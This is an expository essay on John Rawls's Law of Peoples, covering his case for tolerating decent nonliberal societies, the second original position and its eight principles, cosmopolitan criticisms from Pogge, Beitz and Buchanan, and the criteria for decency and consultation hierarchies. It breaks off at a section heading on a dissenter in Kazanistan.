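# Rawls's Law of Peoples and the Toleration of Decent Nonliberal Societies

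## Rawls's liberalism and the question of nonliberal societies

The Law of Peoples is a theory of justice between societies that the American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) developed late in his career. Its central question is how a liberal society's foreign policy should treat a peaceful society that denies its members equal citizenship.

A country might attack no one, let religious minorities worship, and hear complaints through bodies that represent its various groups, yet reserve its highest offices for followers of one faith. A liberal government could impose sanctions until the country reforms, leave it alone while withholding approval, or accept it as an equal. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) argued for acceptance, provided that the society meets certain conditions of decency, including respect for a short list of human rights. He did not consider such a society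 just, because by liberal principles it treats its members unequally. His argument concerned what outsiders may demand of it, and understanding his reasons requires starting with his account of domestic justice.

### Justice within one society

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) looked for principles to govern the "basic structure" of a society, meaning its constitution and its main economic and social arrangements taken together. These institutions shape people's prospects from birth and favour some starting places over others, though nobody has earned their starting place. Rawls therefore asked which terms people would agree on if none could tailor the terms to their own advantage, and he called the resulting theory justice as fairness.

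The imagined agreement takes place in the original position, where the parties choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or even what they value in life. Each wants to do as well as possible and takes no interest in how the others fare. Someone who knew that she belonged to the majority church might vote to make it the state religion, but behind the veil she does not know whether she has a religion at all, so she has good reason to secure equal liberty of conscience for everyone. Since the parties do not know their own goals, they try to secure what Rawls called primary goods, which help with almost any plan of life: rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. He argued that they would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and the "difference principle", which permits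 economic inequalities only where they benefit the worst-off group.

This agreement is hypothetical, a way of working out which reasons should count when citizens argue about justice. Rawls thought readers should accept the result only if they could endorse it on reflection.

Rawls's theory rests on a view of citizens as having two moral powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and revise a conception of the good, or a view of what makes a life worth living. He also distinguished rational people, who pursue their aims by effective means, from reasonable people, who offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if the others do, even when they would gain by breaking them. A strong bargainer who extracts everything he can is rational but not reasonable. The parties in the original position are merely rational. The veil of ignorance makes their agreement fair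 by depriving them of the knowledge they would need to take advantage of one another.

Reasonableness gives rise to the criterion of reciprocity. Anyone who proposes terms of cooperation must believe that other citizens could reasonably agree to them as free and equal people, and not because they are dominated, manipulated or in a weak position. Rawls gave the example of Michael Servetus, whom Calvin wanted to burn for heresy. Servetus could understand Calvin's reasons, but no one could expect him to accept them as a free and equal citizen. Slavery and denying women the vote also fail this test.

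Rawls later applied the criterion between societies as well, with peoples in place of citizens. A people, in his usage, is a politically organised society with its own government, common sympathies and a moral character that makes it willing to limit its interests fairly. A nonliberal society can then meet the criterion in its dealings abroad while failing it at home. Rawls accepted this, insisting that how peoples treat each other is a different matter from how they treat their own members. Much of the later controversy is about whether he could separate the two.

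### Toleration among citizens

Free institutions let people think for themselves, and people who do so end up with different religions and philosophies. Rawls called such outlooks comprehensive doctrines, meaning religious, philosophical or moral views that cover much of life and not only politics. Examples include Catholicism and the liberalisms of Kant and John Stuart Mill. Many conflicting but reasonable doctrines normally flourish in a free society, and Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. He attributed it to honest people weighing complicated evidence and competing values differently, not to stupidity or bad faith, and he thought only oppression could make them all agree.

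Any theory that rests political authority on one philosophy of life, even a liberal one, has difficulty justifying that authority to citizens who reject the philosophy. Mill, for example, admired people who examine their deepest ends and choose their own way of living. Many religious believers reject that ideal, so a state that used it to justify its laws would be governing them by a creed they do not share. These believers can still accept political autonomy, meaning legal independence and an equal share in political power. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls therefore based the terms of political life on ideas already familiar in democratic culture, such as the idea of citizens as free and equal, and left citizens to connect those terms to their own doctrines.

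Rawls argues that people should tolerate reasonable doctrines they reject, and that they can do so without doubting their own. Reasonable people hold different doctrines, which cannot all be true. Still, a person may reasonably hold any one of them, so a believer can think her neighbour mistaken without thinking him unreasonable. But if he is reasonable, she would be unreasonable to use state power to suppress his view, even if her side had a majority.

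Rawls hoped that citizens would then reach what he called an overlapping consensus, in which people with opposed doctrines endorse the same political principles, each for reasons internal to their own doctrine. He had used the phrase in passing in 1971, while discussing civil disobedience, for cases where people reach the same political judgment from different premises. By *Justice as Fairness: Political, Not Metaphysical* (1985), he wanted the consensus to include all the opposing doctrines likely to persist and win adherents in a more or less just democracy. Rawls (1987) then devoted an article to the idea, *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*.

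Rawls called an argument by the Muslim legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im a "perfect example" of overlapping consensus. An-Na'im argued in 1990 that Muhammad's earlier teachings, from the Mecca period, contain the permanent message of Islam, and that the later Medina teachings were a concession to seventh-century conditions. On that reading, Islamic law supports constitutional democracy, the equality of men and women, and freedom of religion. Non-Muslims can support the same constitution for their own reasons.

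Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with the position of Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe. They sometimes tolerated each other, but either side would have imposed its faith if it had become dominant. Rawls called such a truce a modus vivendi. It lasts only as long as the balance of power does, whereas an overlapping consensus can survive a shift in that balance because citizens believe its principles are right.

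This kind of toleration protects doctrines only within a liberal constitution. A citizen may believe that God reserves high office for the faithful, and may say so and vote accordingly, but no legislature may turn the belief into law. A foreign society with a religious qualification for office has made it law. Rawls held that the same reasoning about toleration applies between societies as between citizens. But liberals would then be tolerating coercive institutions abroad that they would not permit at home, and the domestic argument does not obviously justify this.

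### From a few pages in 1971 to a book in 1999

*A Theory of Justice* deals with a single society, which Rawls treated as a closed system isolated from all others. He took up international questions only in section 58, while discussing conscientious refusal to serve in war. That context reflects the American war in Vietnam, which Rawls had spoken out against and which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, led him to consider how citizens could conscientiously resist their government's aggression.

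Samuel Freeman's *Rawls* (2007) explains the argument of section 58. Representatives of nations, who don't know the facts about their own societies, agree on rules for dealing with one another. Each looks after its own nation's interest, but Rawls defined that interest in moral terms. A just state wants above all to preserve its just institutions, and does not seek power or economic gain for their own sake. Rawls wrote that there would be "no surprises" in the outcome, and the principles largely resemble twentieth-century international law.

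Toleration became central in Rawls's Oxford Amnesty lecture of 12 February 1993, also called *The Law of Peoples*. Rawls (1993) explicitly argued by analogy that just as a citizen must respect other people's comprehensive doctrines if they pursue them within a reasonable political conception of justice, a liberal society must respect societies organised around such doctrines if their institutions meet certain conditions. On this view, insisting that every society be liberal would violate liberalism's own principle of toleration.

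Rawls was never satisfied with the published lecture, because he thought he had tried to cover too much in it and had left it open to misreading. He gave three seminars on the subject at Princeton in April 1995, rewrote them during 1997 and 1998, and published the result in 1999 with an essay on public reason, his account of the kinds of reasons citizens owe one another in politics. The people he thanked for comments on the drafts included Thomas Pogge and Charles Beitz, two of his main critics on international justice.

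In the lecture, Rawls described the nonliberal societies he considered acceptable as "well-ordered and just" and spoke of a "just consultation hierarchy". In the book he called them "decent", a term he defined as weaker than "reasonable", and said outright that they do not treat their members justly as free and equal citizens. The later position is more candid but harder to defend, because it requires liberal peoples to give equal standing to societies they judge unjust.

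Rawls kept much the same method. Representatives of liberal peoples agree on eight principles in a second original position, and representatives of decent peoples then agree to the same eight. Freeman warns against reading the outcome as relativism because, in his view, Rawls still believed that every society has a duty to become just by liberal standards. The book adds an account of how liberal peoples should treat societies that have not done so.

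### Five kinds of society

Rawls sorted the world's societies into five kinds. He called two of them, liberal peoples and decent peoples, "well-ordered". Those that follow the Law of Peoples in dealing with one another make up the Society of Peoples.

| Kind of society | What marks it | How well-ordered peoples should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal people | Constitutional democracy with equal basic rights | As an equal member of the Society of Peoples |
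| Decent people | Nonliberal but peaceful; honours human rights; gives its members a substantial political role, for instance through groups | As an equal member of the Society of Peoples |
| Outlaw state | Refuses to follow the Law of Peoples, by aggression or by violating human rights | With self-defence, pressure and, in grave cases, intervention |
| Burdened society | History, poverty or political culture makes a liberal or decent regime hard to achieve | With assistance until it can sustain such a regime |
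| Benevolent absolutism | Honours human rights but gives its members no meaningful part in political decisions | As a society outside the Society of Peoples that keeps its right of self-defence |

Some of the boundaries between Rawls's categories are not obvious from their names. A state that persecutes a minority but threatens none of its neighbours is still an outlaw state. A society whose benevolent monarch respects human rights but consults nobody fails to qualify as decent only because it lacks consultation. Rawls writes in his introduction that benevolent absolutisms "honor human rights", but some sixty pages later he says they honor only "most human rights". He describes just one type of decent society in detail, the decent hierarchical people, but leaves room for others.

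The classification follows a division between ideal and nonideal theory. In ideal theory, Rawls assumed that everyone complies with the principles and that conditions are favourable enough for good institutions. Nonideal theory drops those assumptions to cover outlaw states, which will not comply, and burdened societies, which lack those conditions. Rawls put ideal theory first, arguing that people cannot judge the steps towards a goal until they know what it is.

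Rawls included decent peoples in the ideal part of his theory, although he thought them unjust. He hoped that they would become more liberal in time, but he wrote that the Law of Peoples would fully achieve its aim once every society was either liberal or decent. Even a world that still contained religious hierarchies could meet that condition.

Rawls called that world a realistic utopia. The phrase builds on Rousseau's plan to take "men as they are and laws as they might be". The project is utopian because it uses moral ideals to describe a just order, and realistic because that order must be workable and suit people's actual psychology. Rawls assumed that people who grow up under just institutions tend to support them. He argued that such a world is possible but did not predict that it will come about. He also thought any realistic scheme must accept the fact of diversity, which he expected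 to be greater among the world's peoples than within any one of them.

### Why admirers expected something else

In this debate, cosmopolitanism is the view that individuals everywhere, not societies, are the ultimate units of moral concern in global justice. It does not require a world government. Its liberal defenders usually conclude that all human beings should have the same basic liberties and that some egalitarian principle should govern the distribution of wealth worldwide.

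Many readers thought that Rawls's own premises supported a global theory of justice, since people no more deserve the country they are born in than the wealth or poverty they are born into. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* traces the argument to two early books. Beitz argued in 1979 that global trade and political interdependence had created a worldwide scheme of cooperation, so the veil of ignorance should also conceal a person's citizenship. Pogge wrote in 1989 that nationality is "just one further deep contingency", like race, sex or class. Both wanted a global original position with individuals as its parties, and both thought that the difference principle would then apply worldwide.

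The spirit of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) encouraged cosmopolitans more than its text did. Rawls warned in the opening pages that the law of nations might need different principles, reached in a different way. Freeman argues for starting with a single society because people cannot opt out of its rules, which the state enforces, and because without social cooperation they would not develop language, reason or a moral sense. Cooperation between countries, in his view, is useful but largely voluntary. Cosmopolitans reply that this difference is one of degree and shrinks as economies become more integrated.

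The choice of starting point matters greatly for the treatment of nonliberal societies. Individuals in a global original position would presumably choose equal liberal rights for everyone, which would condemn the country with the religious qualification for office from the outset. Rawls objected that this approach assumes that only liberal societies are acceptable, which was the question in dispute.

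## Peoples as the parties to the agreement

Rawls made peoples the parties to his international agreement, rather than individuals or states as traditionally understood. Critics have focused on the exclusion of individuals, though some also doubt that peoples in his sense exist.

### How a people differs from a state

Rawls gives a liberal people three features. It has a reasonably just constitutional democracy that serves its fundamental interests, its citizens share what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies", and it has a moral nature, meaning it holds firmly to a conception of right and justice. A decent people does not have a constitutional democracy, but like a liberal people, it offers other peoples fair terms and keeps to them.

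The political feature requires that citizens actually control their government through elections, and that the government neither pursue bureaucratic ambitions of its own nor serve large private fortunes that escape public scrutiny. In a footnote, Rawls complains that where politicians depend on rich donors, lobbyists in effect write the laws that Congress passes. By his own description, it is not obvious whether the United States is a liberal people, though he does not raise the question.

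Mill defined a nationality by its members' "common sympathies," which make them cooperate more willingly with one another than with outsiders and want to live under one government that they run themselves. A shared language, religion or descent can produce these sympathies, though Mill thought a shared political history was the strongest source. Rawls admits that if a people needed a common language and history, hardly any democracy would qualify, because conquest and immigration have mixed most of their populations. So he starts from the sympathies themselves, whatever produced them, and hopes that principles for this simple case will later help with countries whose citizens share less. He also believes that a just government could meet the reasonable cultural needs of several ethnic groups.

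Peoples differ from states mainly in their moral nature. For three centuries after the Thirty Years' War ended in 1648, international law allowed a state to go to war to pursue its own policies and to treat its own population much as it liked. Rawls denies peoples both powers. A just society with no neighbours would need police and courts but not an army, since its government may not turn one on its own citizens. Domestic justice therefore cannot by itself establish a right to wage war, and a government has only those war powers that other peoples could accept in a fair agreement. The same agreement limits what it may do at home. Rawls thought this fitted the direction of international law, which since the Second World War has tended to restrict war to self-defence and collective security and to limit what governments may do to their own populations.

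How far a state differs from a people depends on the state's aims. Rawls writes that the difference is enormous if a state ignores reciprocity and pursues empire, religious converts, national glory or economic superiority over its rivals. He quotes the Athenian envoys in Thucydides, who told the Spartans that the weak had always been subject to the strong. A liberal society that fights for wealth, natural resources or power stops honouring the Law of Peoples and becomes an outlaw state, and Rawls concedes that "so-called liberal societies" sometimes do this.

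The review essay *Critical Notice of John Rawls The Law of Peoples* reads Rawls as assuming that peoples more or less coincide with existing states. On this reading, he wanted to avoid the realist picture of states as seekers of power and advantage, and did not object to present borders.

Rawls needed peoples as the parties because he wanted an agreement that its members would honor from conviction. He says that he can attribute moral motives to peoples but not to states. This makes agreement easier to reach, because he has defined the parties as willing to cooperate. Whether governments can behave this way is a separate, historical question.

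### The second original position

A liberal people wants to protect its independence, its territory, its free institutions and culture, and the security and well-being of its citizens. Rawls adds an interest he takes from Rousseau, *amour-propre*, which here means a people's proper self-respect, based on a shared awareness of its past trials and achievements. A people with this self-respect insists that other peoples recognise it as an equal. States have also gone to war over their honour, but Rawls thinks a just people differs in being fully prepared to give others the same recognition it asks for itself.

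These interests guide the representatives in the second original position. Each represents one liberal people and tries to do as well for it as possible. The representatives do not know the size of their people's territory or population, its strength relative to others, its natural resources or level of economic development. Because they know that their society is liberal, they do know that its conditions are good enough for constitutional democracy. A representative who could be speaking for either Luxembourg or the United States has little reason to propose a rule that lets strong countries take land from weak ones.

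The agreement between peoples differs from the domestic one in several ways, but it too is hypothetical. Rawls uses it to work out what citizens of different liberal democracies would regard as fair terms between their countries, though he says it does not guarantee that he has got them right.

| | Agreement within a liberal society | Agreement between peoples |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the parties represent | Individual citizens | Liberal peoples and, in a separate run, decent peoples |
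| What the parties do not know | The citizens' class, talents and values | Territory, population, relative strength, resources and economic development |
| What guides the parties | The citizens' need for primary goods | The people's independence, security, institutions and self-respect |
| What they choose between | Rival principles, such as Rawls's own and utilitarianism | Interpretations of one list of eight principles |

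Rawls sees no need to hide a liberal people's religion or philosophy from its representative, because a liberal society has no comprehensive doctrine of its own, although its citizens and their associations have them. This reasoning does not apply to a decent people, which may well have an official religion.

The eight principles, slightly shortened, are these:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and others must respect this.
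2. Peoples must keep their treaties and undertakings.
3. Peoples are equal and take part in making the agreements that bind them.
4. Peoples must not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. Peoples may fight in self-defence but may not start wars for other reasons.
6. Peoples must honour human rights.
7. Peoples must observe certain limits on how they fight.
8. Peoples must help others whose unfavourable conditions prevent them from having a just or decent regime.

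Rawls calls the list incomplete, and some of its principles need qualifying. The rule against intervention does not apply when an outlaw state gravely violates human rights, and a people's independence does not protect it from condemnation for such violations. The representatives would also set up organisations to keep trade fair, lend money and do work like that of the United Nations. Larger peoples could contribute more to these bodies and benefit more from them, much as citizens of a just society accept some inequalities once their basic equality is secure. The representatives would not set up a world government, which Rawls, following Kant, expected to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of civil wars.

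In *A Theory of Justice*, the parties compare Rawls's principles with several rivals, including the utilitarian principle of producing the greatest total or average well-being. Rawls quickly dismisses this principle for relations between peoples. Suppose a dam would flood the farmland of a small people and supply cheap power to a much larger neighbour. If the gains exceeded the losses, a utilitarian rule would require the small people to accept the flood. Rawls says that no people with its own government is prepared to accept, as a first principle, that benefits to another people can outweigh hardships to itself.

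The argument is rather quick, because a representative behind the veil of ignorance does not know whether her people will be upstream or downstream, and might think the average result a good bet. Rawls must be thinking of what peoples could accept afterwards, once the farmers know who they are. He adds that the world's peoples hold even more diverse doctrines than the citizens of one democracy, so it would be hard to persuade the losers that the larger total was worth their sacrifice.

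Once utilitarianism is ruled out, the representatives are not given a list of alternative principles to choose from. Rawls takes the eight principles from the history and practice of international law, and says that the representatives reflect on their advantages and see no reason to depart from them. He mentions one obvious rival, the old European rule that a state may go to war in the rational pursuit of its interests, and says that liberal peoples would reject it because they have nothing to gain from such wars. The representatives mostly debate how to interpret the eight principles. For example, they have to decide how far a government's authority over its own population should extend, and Rawls's limits on sovereignty are one interpretation.

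Thomas Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, calls this a "bald assurance". He has a point. Rawls can reply that, as in the domestic case, he starts from equality and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to depart from it. But in the domestic case he also asked whether some departures would benefit everyone, and he compared the results of different principles in detail. He makes no such comparison in the international case, even for the duty to help other peoples, which he calls especially controversial.

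### The separate agreement of decent peoples

Rawls repeats the thought experiment with representatives of decent hierarchical peoples, which secure basic human rights and consult their members through recognised groups. Since these peoples do not wage aggressive war, he argues, their representatives respect the independence of others and accept an equal footing as fair. Each people also has a common good idea of justice, meaning its own view of what serves the important interests of all its members. Its representatives therefore try to protect the members' human rights and welfare and the people's security. They also value trade and accept that peoples should help one another in times of need. Rawls concludes that they would adopt the same eight principles.

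Rawls does not use an original position to design the domestic institutions of a decent people, because that argument presupposes free and equal citizens, and a decent hierarchical people does not regard its members that way. His aim is to let liberal citizens assure themselves that their own foreign policy is reasonable from a nonliberal point of view, not to prescribe justice to decent peoples.

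In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, a response to the Amnesty lecture, Pogge (1994) doubted that two groups deliberating separately would come up with the same list. He wrote that many hierarchical societies could perhaps live with human rights, but that this hardly shows they would choose to be bound by them. And liberal representatives would presumably want more than Rawls gives them, including freedom of speech, democratic rights and equal liberty of conscience.

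Rawls can explain why the hierarchical societies accept human rights, since he counts a people as decent only if it honours them. But then the second meeting includes only those who already accept the most contentious item, so their agreement shows little. His answer about the liberals is less clear. They know that they represent liberal societies that want to protect liberal institutions, yet they agree to a very short list. The most likely explanation is that they want to leave room for decent peoples, in which case a commitment to toleration has shaped the agreement from the start.

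As Pogge notes, Rawls gives burdened societies, benevolent absolutisms and outlaw states no representative at either meeting. The exclusion of burdened societies is odd, because the duty to help peoples in unfavourable conditions exists for their sake, yet only potential donors discuss how far it should go.

An obvious objection to treating decent peoples as equals is that a people that denies some of its own members equal liberty of conscience seems poorly placed to claim equality with other peoples. Rawls replies that equality can hold between groups as well as individuals, where it is appropriate to the case. A government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals on a question of policy, although only the Catholic Church is a hierarchy. Outsiders can likewise treat two universities as equals even if one chooses its president by consulting recognised groups and the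 other by a vote that includes undergraduates.

These examples show that Rawls's position is consistent, but they are weaker support for the claim that countries should be treated equally. A Catholic who dislikes the hierarchy can leave the Church and remain a full citizen, and the state will protect her if anyone tries to stop her. Someone born into a decent hierarchical society has to obey its laws or leave the country. Rawls requires such a society to allow and assist emigration, but he concedes that this does not give emigrants a right to be accepted anywhere else. Moving abroad is also a much bigger step than changing churches.

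### Whether real populations are peoples

In 1994 Pogge also doubted that the notion of a people is clear enough for the role Rawls gives it. In many parts of the world, borders do not follow ethnicity, language, culture or history, and whether a group is a people seems to be a matter of degree. He preferred to divide sovereignty among several levels of government, above and below the state, so that less would depend on any one boundary.

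Ten years later Pogge divided the complaint into two. First, it is unclear which groups count as peoples. He mentions the Kurds, the Chechens, the Maori and the Sami among hundreds of nations that straddle borders or live inside larger ones. Second, it is unclear who belongs to a given people. Membership might depend on passports, culture, descent, choice or some mixture, and a person might belong to more than one. Rawls does not deal with such questions, though anyone setting up a Society of Peoples would have to.

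The easiest reply is to take borders as they stand and treat the population of each well-ordered state as a people. Rawls's remarks on territory suggest this approach. He accepts that borders are historically arbitrary, but he argues that land deteriorates unless a definite agent is responsible for looking after it and bears the loss for failing to do so. A people takes on this responsibility through its government. Rawls also allows peoples to change these units by consent. If Belgium and the Netherlands wanted to become one country, the voters in each would have to approve the union after a thorough discussion. This approach makes the notion of a people precise enough to use, but it leaves common sympathies very little role in defining one.

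The philosopher Allen Buchanan raises another objection in *Rawls's Law of Peoples* (2000). He finds it plausible that representatives of peoples should choose the rules for relations between states. But he argues that the populations of states are not peoples in Rawls's sense, and that the representatives would choose quite different principles if they remembered this. In his view, Rawls's failure to consider this partly explains why the Law of Peoples contains no principles for conflicts between groups within a state. He also blames Rawls's neglect of global institutions for the absence of principles of distributive justice. Buchanan concludes that Rawls wrote rules for a "vanished Westphalian world". The phrase refers to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which scholars traditionally treat as the beginning of the system of sovereign states.

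A representative who knows that her country may contain a large minority with its own language and a history of seeking independence would want to know when a region may secede, how much self-government a minority may claim and whether a neighbouring country may support the minority. She cannot answer these questions by looking after the interests of her people, because the two sides in such a conflict disagree about whether they are one people or two.

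Rawls holds that no people may exercise self-determination by subjugating another, and that a people that restricts the rights of its minorities cannot complain when others condemn it. He also holds that the American South had no right to secede in 1860–61, because it did so to preserve slavery. These limits rule out some bad claims but give no guidance about a peaceful region that wants to leave a reasonably just state.

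Rawls might say that he deliberately chose a simplified case and meant to add the complications later. That approach is reasonable if his original results still hold once the complications are added, but Buchanan argues that they do not.

### Whether the two theories fit together

Pogge's charge of incoherence does not depend on where the borders lie. In the 1994 article, he assumed for the sake of argument that every person belongs to exactly one people and that each people has its own territory.

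In *A Theory of Justice*, only the interests of individuals ultimately count, and an association matters because individuals care about it. Pogge argues that the agreement between peoples gives no weight to the interests of individuals, only to a people's interest in remaining an equal, independent and well-ordered society. He finds this especially strange because Rawls describes both liberal and decent societies as caring about the good of their members, so their representatives could give at least some weight to the interests that both recognise.

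Pogge had earlier illustrated the problem with a variation on the original position. In it, the parties who represent a society's citizens have chosen its domestic principles and must now brief the delegate who will speak for the society abroad. They would ask for international rules that support just institutions at home. But they wanted those institutions for the citizens' sake, so they would also tell the delegate to consider every other way international rules affect the citizens' lives, including how rich their society will be. Pogge thought liberals should therefore want the delegates to represent persons in the first place.

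He also noticed that the two sets of parties have different tasks. The domestic parties choose a standard for judging institutions, and citizens then work out which institutions meet it in their circumstances. Whether to allow private ownership of factories, for example, depends largely on which system does most for the worst-off. The representatives of peoples choose rules of conduct directly, without an underlying standard that peoples could use to revise the rules as the world changes. Pogge grants that fixed rules might reduce both errors and corrupt judgments, but he sees no explanation of why this should be decisive internationally but not domestically. He adds that Rawls designed his domestic theory for a closed and self-sufficient system, which describes the whole world better than it describes any country.

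In *A Poggean passport for fairness?*, the political theorist Shmuel Nili defends the coherence of the two theories against these objections. Nili argues that individual interests do count, since a society qualifies for the agreement only if it secures its members' basic human rights, including a right to the means of subsistence, and gives them some voice in political decisions. The theory leaves out individuals' interest in being about as well off as people in other countries. On Nili's reading, nothing in *A Theory of Justice* requires Rawls to include it.

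The reading draws on Rousseau to argue that people need others to recognise them as equals, and that in a modern society they get this recognition mainly from public institutions that affirm their rights. Nili adds the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that citizens of a democracy are subject to its laws and also the people in whose name it makes them. Because they share responsibility for the laws, they can demand a justification from one another that they cannot demand from foreigners. A public standard of justice would then belong inside sovereign states, and rules of conduct would be enough between them.

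This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence. Nili claims only that this reading of *A Theory of Justice* is possible, as is Pogge's more cosmopolitan one, and still believes that the Law of Peoples fails as a guide to the actual world. But the reply raises a difficulty about decent peoples. If self-respect depends on having one's rights publicly affirmed, then people who officially have fewer rights than their neighbours lack part of what Rawls considered perhaps the most important primary good. Nili suggests that consultation preserves a crucial element of it. That may be true of some groups, but members of a minority that the law bars from high office know that their official status is lower.

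Freeman (2006), in *The law of peoples, social cooperation, human rights, and distributive justice*, also answers the charge by grounding political justice in social cooperation. He emphasises that Rawls was writing principles for the foreign policy of liberal peoples. A society may owe its members more than human rights without outsiders having the right to impose the rest.

### One agreement for all persons

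In the global original position that Beitz and Pogge proposed, the parties would represent individuals and could even ask whether there should be separate states. Rawls objected that if everyone in the world has the rights of a liberal citizen, liberal governments should work to make every other society liberal. He thought this foreign policy begged the question, since nobody can rule out an acceptable nonliberal society without first trying to work out a reasonable Law of Peoples.

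This seems unfair to the cosmopolitans, who derive the result rather than assume it. They start from the idea that all human beings are free and equal, much as Rawls derived equal liberty from the same idea about citizens. They could also make the same complaint about Rawls. If only peoples have representatives, nobody represents a dissenter in a decent hierarchy, so it is no surprise that the outcome suits the hierarchy. A global original position also need not lead to pressure on every nonliberal country. Pogge agrees with Rawls that a just world order can include some nonliberal societies, and the parties might well want to limit outside interference because of the harm it does.

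So Rawls needs a reason for not starting with the freedom and equality of all persons. Leif Wenar, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Rawls, finds one in Rawls's concern with legitimacy. Within a democratic society, Rawls had justified coercive power by ideas already familiar in its public culture, including the idea of citizens as free and equal. Wenar argues that global politics also has a public culture, but that it is mainly about how nations should treat one another and has no comparable shared idea of all human beings as free and equal citizens of the world.

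Wenar's interpretation makes sense of much of Rawls, but it rests on a contestable reading of international documents. The first article of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights affirms that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. Rawls set this article aside as a statement of "liberal aspirations". A cosmopolitan could reply that governments have been endorsing those aspirations for decades. It is also hard to see why a legitimate order should depend so heavily on current ideas, when most of them came from governments whose people often had no say.

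Beitz (1999) describes the disagreement as one between social liberalism and cosmopolitan liberalism. Social liberals take the nation-state as basic and support international transfers as far as countries need them to sustain just institutions. Cosmopolitan liberals hold that global institutions should be designed with equal concern for each individual's interests. In *Rawls's Law of peoples*, Beitz (2000) treats Rawls's book as a powerful case for social liberalism, although Beitz's own sympathies are cosmopolitan. He thinks the main theoretical difference is that Rawls tends to see a society as a moral agent, with its own interests and a capacity to take responsibility for its choices over time.

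Rawls imagines two societies that both satisfy his domestic principles, although the poorest people in one are worse off than the poorest in the other. If a transfer could help the poorer group without making either society unjust, a cosmopolitan would have a reason to favour it, but the Law of Peoples gives none.

The difference also affects the country that reserves its highest offices for followers of one faith. In a global original position, a woman from a religious minority there would have her own representative, who would not know her religion and so would want her to be eligible for any office. In Rawls's agreement, only the representative of the whole country speaks for her, and that representative follows the country's common good idea of justice and has no reason to raise the matter. Her protection depends on the conditions her country had to meet before it could take part.

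## What makes a nonliberal society decent

Rawls sets two criteria that a hierarchical society must meet before it can take part in the agreement between peoples. One concerns its conduct abroad and the other its legal system. He explains what each criterion involves, without deriving either from a definition of decency, and leaves readers to judge whether a society that meets both is acceptable. He predicts that most reasonable citizens of liberal societies will judge that it is.

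### The two criteria

The first criterion is that the society has no aggressive aims. It recognises that it must pursue its legitimate ends through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means. It may let religion shape its government and may seek more influence in the world, but it must respect the political order and independence of other societies, including their religious and civil liberties. A religious state could therefore send missionaries to a liberal neighbour but could not fund a coup there. Rawls contrasts such a society with the leading European states of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, which fought wars over religion.

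The second criterion has three parts:

- The legal system secures human rights for all members of the people, in accordance with the society's common good idea of justice. These are the urgent human rights on Rawls's short list, such as freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience.
- The legal system imposes genuine moral duties and obligations on everyone in the territory.
- Judges and other officials sincerely and not unreasonably believe that a common good idea of justice guides the law.

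The requirement that law impose moral duties distinguishes it from orders backed by force. A slave obeys to avoid punishment, whereas a member of a decent society can recognise a duty to pay a tax, even if she dislikes it, because she can see how it fits her society's view of the common good. She need not think of herself as an equal citizen, because a decent hierarchical society regards people first as responsible members of groups, each with a part to play.

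Rawls took much of this from the legal philosopher Philip Soper, whose *A Theory of Law* (1984) used similar conditions to distinguish a legal system from a set of coercive commands. Rawls treated them as conditions for a decent legal system, not as a definition of law. He held that a slave society lacks a decent legal system, but he didn't want to have to argue that the American South before the Civil War had no legal system at all.

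Officials' belief that the law serves everyone must be reasonable as well as sincere. A judge who holds this belief while the police routinely torture a minority may be sincere, but his belief is unreasonable. Requiring sincerity has the odd consequence that two countries could have the same laws and treat their members the same way, yet only one would be decent, because the judges in the other don't believe what they say in court. Rawls makes this less odd by requiring officials to show their good faith by publicly defending the law's demands to anyone who questions them. Outsiders can at least observe whether officials give reasons.

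A decent society may also have an official religion or philosophy, provided that it is not "fully unreasonable". By Rawls's standard, a fully reasonable doctrine supports full and equal liberty of conscience, and a fully unreasonable one denies that liberty entirely. He thinks many traditional doctrines lie between the two because they allow some liberty of conscience but not an equal amount for everyone. The established religion may have privileges, but the state may not persecute other religions or deny their followers the conditions they need to practise in peace and without fear. Rawls does not say how much liberty is required beyond this, so a state that confines a minority's worship to a few licensed buildings might qualify, as might one that pays for the minority's churches.

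### Consultation without equal votes

A decent hierarchical people must have a consultation hierarchy, a set of bodies that represent groups and that the rulers must hear and answer. This requirement also limits how far a government may go in pursuing national goals. If a country's common aim is to become more devout, for example, Rawls allows its government to encourage devotion, but not to maximise it by ignoring the consultation procedure, because that procedure protects people's rights and duties. The common good idea of justice therefore constrains the common aim, and a society can have such an idea of justice without having a common aim.

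He gives six guidelines for the procedure and admits that they are not precise:

1. The government must consult all groups.
2. Each member of the people must belong to a group.
3. Each group must have a body to represent it, and at least some members of that body must belong to the group and share its fundamental interests.
4. The rulers, who make the final decision, must weigh the views of every body they consult, and officials must explain and justify the decision if called upon.
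5. The decision should follow the society's special priorities.
6. Those priorities must fit into an overall scheme of cooperation, with explicit and fair terms for each group.

Rawls draws on a view he attributes to Hegel to explain why a decent society might give representatives to groups rather than individuals. On this view, people who each have one vote as individuals tend to think about their private economic interests, which weakens the bonds of community, whereas people who vote as members of an estate, corporation or association think about broader political questions. Hegel used this argument against the direct suffrage in a constitution that the King of Württemberg proposed in 1815–16, complaining that it treated citizens as "isolated atoms". As Rawls notes, Hegel still supported the king's liberal constitution against the conservative estates, so he evidently did not consider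 the objection decisive.

People in a decent society have a right to express political dissent at some point in the procedure, often when their group is choosing its representatives. The government must take the dissent seriously and give a conscientious reply. Officials may not refuse to listen by claiming that the dissenters are incompetent, because that would make the regime paternalistic. Dissenters may protest again if they explain why the reply did not satisfy them, and the government should then give a fuller answer.

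The duty to reply matters because rulers can consult people for bad reasons. Rawls acknowledges in a footnote that consultation in Islamic political institutions often helped the caliph obtain promises of loyalty or find out how strong the opposition was. A ruler who consults people for those purposes does not need to explain anything to them.

### A dissenter in Kazanistan

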